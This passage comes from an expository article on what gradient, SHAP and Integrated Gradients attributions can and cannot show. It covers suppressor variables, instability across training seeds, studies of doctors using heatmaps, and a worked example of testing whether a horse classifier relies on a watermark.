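By this definition, a gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Adding a tiny ripple to such a function can give it any gradient at one point, so for every function the gradient rules out, another with nearly the same outputs remains possible. SHAP values aren't informative about decision trees in general either, but they are if the trees are known to be shallow.

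Gradients become informative when both the slopes and the curvature of the model are known to be small. A Taylor expansion shows how knowing the curvature helps. With one feature and a second derivative no larger than $L$ in size,

$$\big|F(x + \delta) - F(x) - F'(x)\,\delta\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L \delta^2.$$

Suppose the score's slope with respect to a feature is 2, and the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the feature. If $L = 4$, raising the feature by 0.1 raises the score by between 0.18 and 0.22. If $L = 100$, the change in the score lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so the score could rise or fall. Users of an image network seldom know $L$, and a ReLU network has bends where the slope jumps, so no finite $L$ exists there.

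The two theories complement each other. Bilodeau and colleagues make methods that compare the input with a baseline fail by changing the model far from the input, while the ripple makes the gradient fail by changing the model at the input. Günther and colleagues analyse the raw gradient, and their results carry over to anything calculated from it, but not automatically to Integrated Gradients, which also uses gradients elsewhere along the path.

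Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This seems too strong for research and debugging, because training doesn't produce arbitrary functions and gradient norms found 98% of the planted tokens in the BERT experiments. Their conclusion is more convincing when the person receiving the explanation has reason to distrust the provider. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation, and Günther and colleagues doubt that today's methods could satisfy it without additional information.

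*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider of an explanation attach a plain statement of what the user may and may not conclude from it. One sample card tells a rejected loan applicant to raise her savings to 100 German marks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that a change of job could invalidate it. The card for SHAP values in medical diagnosis includes several explanations, to show how stable they are, and information about whether strong interactions between features prevent the values from explaining the prediction.

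Because the loan model is a decision tree, a program can work out exactly where the advice holds. An image network with 150,528 inputs has no comparably simple description. The cards are designed for tabular data, but similar *saliency cards* for image methods have existed since 2023.

### From the network to the world

A correct statement about a network may not be true of the disease, animal or opinion that the network predicts. A *suppressor variable*, for example, is a feature that has no statistical association with the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

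Suppose a disease shows up as a bright spot on the retina with brightness $s$, and the lighting of the photograph adds $b$ to every pixel. A pixel on the spot has the value $x_1 = s + b$, and a pixel in an otherwise black corner has the value $x_2 = b$. A network that computes $x_1 - x_2$ outputs $s$. With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the inputs are 0.9 and 0.4, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives them attributions of 0.9 and −0.4. The corner's brightness comes only from the lighting, which has nothing to do with the disease, but a doctor who sees the negative attribution might conclude that a bright corner is evidence against the disease.

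*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods that give importance to such features, including the plain gradient, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The article treats this as a problem with the methods, which it is for anyone who wants to learn about the disease from a heatmap. But for a developer, −0.4 is correct, because the network uses the corner and brightening it would lower the score. A method that gave the corner zero would hide this dependence, which could matter if a new camera had uneven lighting.

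Attribution maps can also vary with the random seed used in training. *Signal or noise?* compares maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Maps from networks trained on the same data for the same task, but with different seeds, had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the recording should matter.

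The axiom of implementation invariance, to which the study relates this result, doesn't apply here because networks with similar accuracy need not compute the same function. Each map may be right about its own network. The low correlation is still a strong argument against using a single network's map to discover which parts of a heartbeat indicate a condition. A better method is to train several networks and look for what their maps have in common.

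Caraker and colleagues describe a related problem with strongly correlated features. For example, income and the debt-to-income ratio carry overlapping information, so one training run may produce a credit model that relies mostly on income, while another produces one that relies mostly on the ratio. A feature ranking must then change between runs, be wrong about some of the models, or declare a tie. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable feature rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties.

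Much of the evidence comes from SHAP values for boosted decision trees, and the result is about retraining. It doesn't rule out explaining the one model that a bank uses, but it does mean the bank can't cite that model's feature ranking as evidence that income matters more than debt to whether people repay their loans.

Sarpong and Commey point out that interpreting attributions causally also requires assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. Changing the income in a person's file is an experiment that anyone with access can run on the model. But someone who actually earns more may also pay off debts, move house and grow older in the meantime, and the model's response to the income field alone doesn't predict the outcome of all these changes.

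A heatmap also highlights a location but doesn't identify which property mattered there. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of the T-wave, the part of a heartbeat's trace that records the heart muscle recovering. If a map highlights the T-wave, the network may have used its height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it, and a doctor would interpret each of these differently.

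### Heatmaps in the hands of doctors

The arguments so far concern what follows logically from an attribution. Whether heatmaps help people make better decisions is an empirical question. They might help, for instance, if a bright spot draws attention to a lesion someone had overlooked.

In 2019, Sayres and colleagues studied ophthalmologists who graded diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs with the help of a network's predicted grades and Integrated Gradients heatmaps. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, this help made grading more accurate than when experts worked alone. Grading took longer at first but became faster with experience, and the doctors grew more confident, especially when they had both the predictions and the heatmaps. But accuracy fell for patients who did not have the disease.

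*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* reports only that accuracy improved and omits the patients for whom the help did harm. Those patients matter in screening, where most people are healthy. One possible cause is that the program stretches every heatmap to the full range of colours, so some spots look bright even in a healthy eye and a doctor may take them for lesions. Greater confidence would make such an error harder to catch. Showing the heatmap on a fixed scale, or only after the doctor has given a first opinion, might reduce the problem.

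In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps for chest X-rays with the areas radiologists marked. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best among the methods tested, but all of them did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. A heatmap that poorly matches a radiologist's outline may still be faithful to the network, which may have used other parts of the image, but a doctor can't use it to locate the abnormality.

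Few studies have yet measured how explanations affect doctors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviews 14 studies of breast X-rays. Five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, seven measured them on the study's own data, and two measured them on outside data. None measured whether the explanations changed radiologists' decisions or workflow. In one benchmark cited in the review, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on a test of whether the heatmap's highest point lies on the lesion.

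Positive results for other kinds of explanation don't carry over to gradient-based attribution. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports gains in screening for early diabetic eye disease, but with a network designed to be interpretable, not gradient heatmaps added to an ordinary one. Its check on the highlighted regions is still worth copying. It counts how many regions contain lesions marked by clinicians and compares the result with randomly placed boxes, excluding boxes in which more than 10% of the pixels are black.

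### Finding faults in a network

Developers have a different aim from doctors. They want to know whether a network has learned something it shouldn't have, and they can retrain it if so.

In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues introduced faults into networks and tested whether attributions would expose them. The methods they tested could reveal that a network relied on the background of its training pictures, but could not reliably identify training examples with wrong labels. The researchers also asked people to decide whether a network was defective. The participants failed to identify the defective networks from the attributions and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

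These results may differ because an attribution can contain evidence of a fault that an observer doesn't recognise, particularly if the highlighted region is plausible. Wrong predictions are easier to interpret, so a developer who has labelled test data should look at the errors first and then use heatmaps to form ideas about their causes.

A background effect is also easier to find if the user already suspects it. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what misleading cue the network has learned. They planted cues in the training data and verified that the networks relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can't show that the blur mattered rather than the objects in the blurred area, just as it can't show that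 sepia toning mattered.

They also found that attributions sometimes indicated that a network depended on a cue when it did not. A developer who trusted such an attribution could remove a harmless watermark from thousands of training images without fixing the real fault.

### A watermark on a photograph of a horse

Suppose a network recognises a horse in a photograph with a photographer's watermark in the corner, and Integrated Gradients gives half the score to the watermark. Let $w$ be 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $h$ the same way for the horse. Both are 0 in the baseline. The table shows three networks that could produce this attribution.

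| Score | Attribution of the watermark | Drop when the watermark is erased | Score for the watermark without a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $wh$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $(w + h)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1,\ w + h)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All three networks give the photograph a score of 1, and the watermark's attribution is 0.5 in each. Erasing the watermark eliminates the prediction in the network that needs both parts, but has no effect in the network that needs only one. A user can't tell these networks apart from the heatmap alone, but could do so with two simple experiments.

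The next table sorts the conclusions that a developer might draw from the heatmap.

| Conclusion | Status | Reason or test |
|---|---|---|
| The score responds to the watermark's pixels somewhere between the baseline and the photograph | Supported | Their attribution would otherwise be zero |
| The watermark accounts for half of the rise in the score along this path | Supported | Holds for the chosen baseline and target score, if there are enough steps |
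| Without the watermark, the score would fall by half | Needs a test | Erase it and run the network again |
| The watermark would make the network see a horse where there is none | Needs a test | Paste it into photographs without horses |
| The network relies on watermarks in general | Needs a test | Repeat both experiments on many photographs |
| The network reads the photographer's name | Needs a test | Change the letters but keep the size and colour |
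| Photographs of horses usually have watermarks | Unsupported | Count them in the training data |
| Another photograph is safe because its heatmap leaves the watermark dark | Unsupported | A black watermark gets zero attribution with a black baseline |

The supported conclusions hold only if the program computed the integral accurately. They are also narrower than most people would like, because they describe the method's comparison of the input with a baseline that users are unlikely to encounter.

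If the developer covers the watermark with a grey rectangle, the network may react to the rectangle itself, which is an unusual object. A better test fills the area with the surrounding texture and, as a control, does the same to an equally large patch elsewhere. Suppose the horse score falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when she fills in the watermark, but only to 0.88 when she fills in a patch of grass. The disturbance alone would not explain so large a drop, so the watermark matters for this photograph.

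She can then repeat the comparison on a few hundred photographs of horses with watermarks, and paste the watermark into a few hundred photographs without horses. If filling in the watermark often lowers the horse score but pasting it in never raises it, the network uses the watermark only in combination with a horse, or with something that usually appears with one, such as a fence. If pasting it in makes the network predict a horse, the developer can demonstrate the fault without a heatmap, and she can repeat the test after retraining to see whether the fault is gone.
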